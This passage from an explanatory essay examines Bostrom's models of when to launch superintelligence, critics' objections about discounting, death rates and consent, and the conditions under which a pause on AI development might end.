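| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

An intermediate rate of safety progress favors the longest wait before launch. Both very slow and very fast progress favor an early launch, because waiting achieves little when progress is very slow, and researchers soon finish most of the work when it is very fast.

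Bostrom then supposes that people discount future years by 3% a year. With an initial risk of 50% and safety improving by 1% a year, this raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, the best wait returns to zero. If the risk is 50%, quality of life doesn't improve and safety makes no progress, the same discounting makes never launching the best choice. So even a model that counts only the interests of people now alive can favor never developing AI, if AI is dangerous enough and safety research makes no progress.

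His more elaborate models assume that researchers learn fastest just after AGI becomes available, because they can then study the system itself. In these models, the best policy is often to reach AGI quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Better longevity medicine would justify a much longer wait. If ordinary death rates fell to their post-AGI level before launch, and people discounted the future only slightly, the best wait could exceed 40 years in the most dangerous cases.

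Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he advises readers not to dwell on the exact numbers.

Most of the criticism concerns whose interests count. In the models, future generations have no weight, and the end of humanity is only as bad as the deaths of the people now alive. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic replied to Bostrom that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Kulveit objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies and doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He added that governments spend far more on living citizens than on distant generations.

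Small changes to the moral assumptions have a large effect on the length of the wait. Another reader recalculated the case with a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years, and they would still expect to live another 1,008 years. Barnett points out that two decades earlier, Bostrom took a utilitarian perspective and concluded that a delay of over 10 million years could be justified to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

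The death rate in the model is also too high for short delays. At a constant rate of one in 40, 2.5% of people die each year, or about 207 million out of 8.3 billion. Bostrom's own daily figure implies 62 million, or about 0.75%. The average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most people alive today will die decades from now, when they are old. Using 0.75% in his formula lengthens the best wait in the same example from 8 months to about 11 years, or somewhat less because the people now alive will age. So even on Bostrom's moral assumptions, the case for such a short pause depends heavily on the simplifying assumption of a constant death rate.

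Other readers asked why the paper doesn't estimate the chance of radical life extension without superintelligence, and whether everyone would get the treatments. If only a small elite lived for 1,400 years, most people would have taken the risk for very little. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life, and calls Bostrom's silence on consent elitist.

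### How a pause would end

The last argument is about planning.

1. A policy counts as a plan only if its supporters can describe the state it leads to.
2. Supporters of a pause can describe neither a lasting world without advanced AI nor the point at which development would resume.
3. Therefore, a pause is not a plan.

It is too much to demand that advocates of a pause describe the world it would lead to. AI companies can't describe the world after superintelligence in any detail either, so racing to build it would fail the same test. But it is reasonable to ask what would end a pause, because people can postpone an unpleasant decision indefinitely. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Even if leaders didn't procrastinate, each new group might be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

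A date is the simplest condition for ending a pause. Rival governments can agree on one without agreeing about the risks, and everyone can tell when it has passed. But it passes whether or not researchers have learned anything. A one-year pause achieves a lot if safety work halves the risk each year, but almost nothing if it reduces the risk by 1% a year. The German example also shows that governments can ignore the date.

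A pause that ends when there is enough evidence of safety is tied to its purpose. Barnett's objection applies mainly to a demand for proof, and governments could accept a lower standard. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk of catastrophe. Suppose regulators think a system is equally likely to have a 10% or a 50% risk. Four straight passes would make them more than 90% confident that the risk is 10%. They would need 19 to be as confident that the risk is 10% and not 20%. Such tests can identify very dangerous systems fairly quickly, but they are poor at distinguishing between similar levels of risk.

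Testing can lengthen or shorten the delay before launch. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, it increases the average delay from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years but slightly raises the risk. Both outcomes depend on decision-makers following the test results, and a company under pressure from investors might not.

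Public consent is a different kind of condition because it concerns who may impose the risk. Haggstrom asks for agreement from a solid majority of the world's population, and rejects unanimity because it would amount to a ban. Nobody has held such a vote. People could agree to a dangerous system because they wanted the money or trusted the wrong expert, so it would make sense to require evidence of safety as well. If most people kept refusing safe AI, the pause would last indefinitely, but as a decision that each generation could reverse.

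The type of pause also affects how easily it ends. Bostrom notes that if the leading company pauses alone, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, probably within months. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of a political movement that stigmatizes superintelligence. An international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, since development couldn't continue anywhere else. The pauses that would do most to prevent a race therefore also have the greatest need for a clear way to end.

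### What each side has to show about non-development

| Position | What it needs | What it does not need |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause is worthwhile | Delay is possible, people would use it well, and the world can survive it | A credible future without advanced AI |
| Advanced AI should never be built | A lasting obstacle, and a world without advanced AI that is better than the gamble | Proof that the obstacle would last forever |
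| A pause is futile | No achievable delay would improve the outcome | The claim that advanced AI is eventually inevitable |
| A pause could become a permanent disaster | A credible path to permanence, and reasons to think the result would be very bad | Certainty, or even a high probability, that it would happen |
| Delay costs too many lives | Advanced AI would save many people soon, and waiting would make it only slightly safer | Any view about whether advanced AI could remain undeveloped |

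Critics who fear a permanent pause depend more on non-development being credible than most supporters of a pause do. They have to explain what would keep a ban in place while computing got cheaper, governments changed and rivals were tempted to cheat. Without an explanation, they have little reason to fear a permanent pause, but a convincing one would also show supporters of a permanent ban how it might last.

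Someone who wants a permanent ban has an easier case to make if they care mainly about the next few centuries. They can point to a treaty that might last 200 years and leave later generations to decide whether to renew it. But they still have to show that people could live reasonably well and safely during that time.
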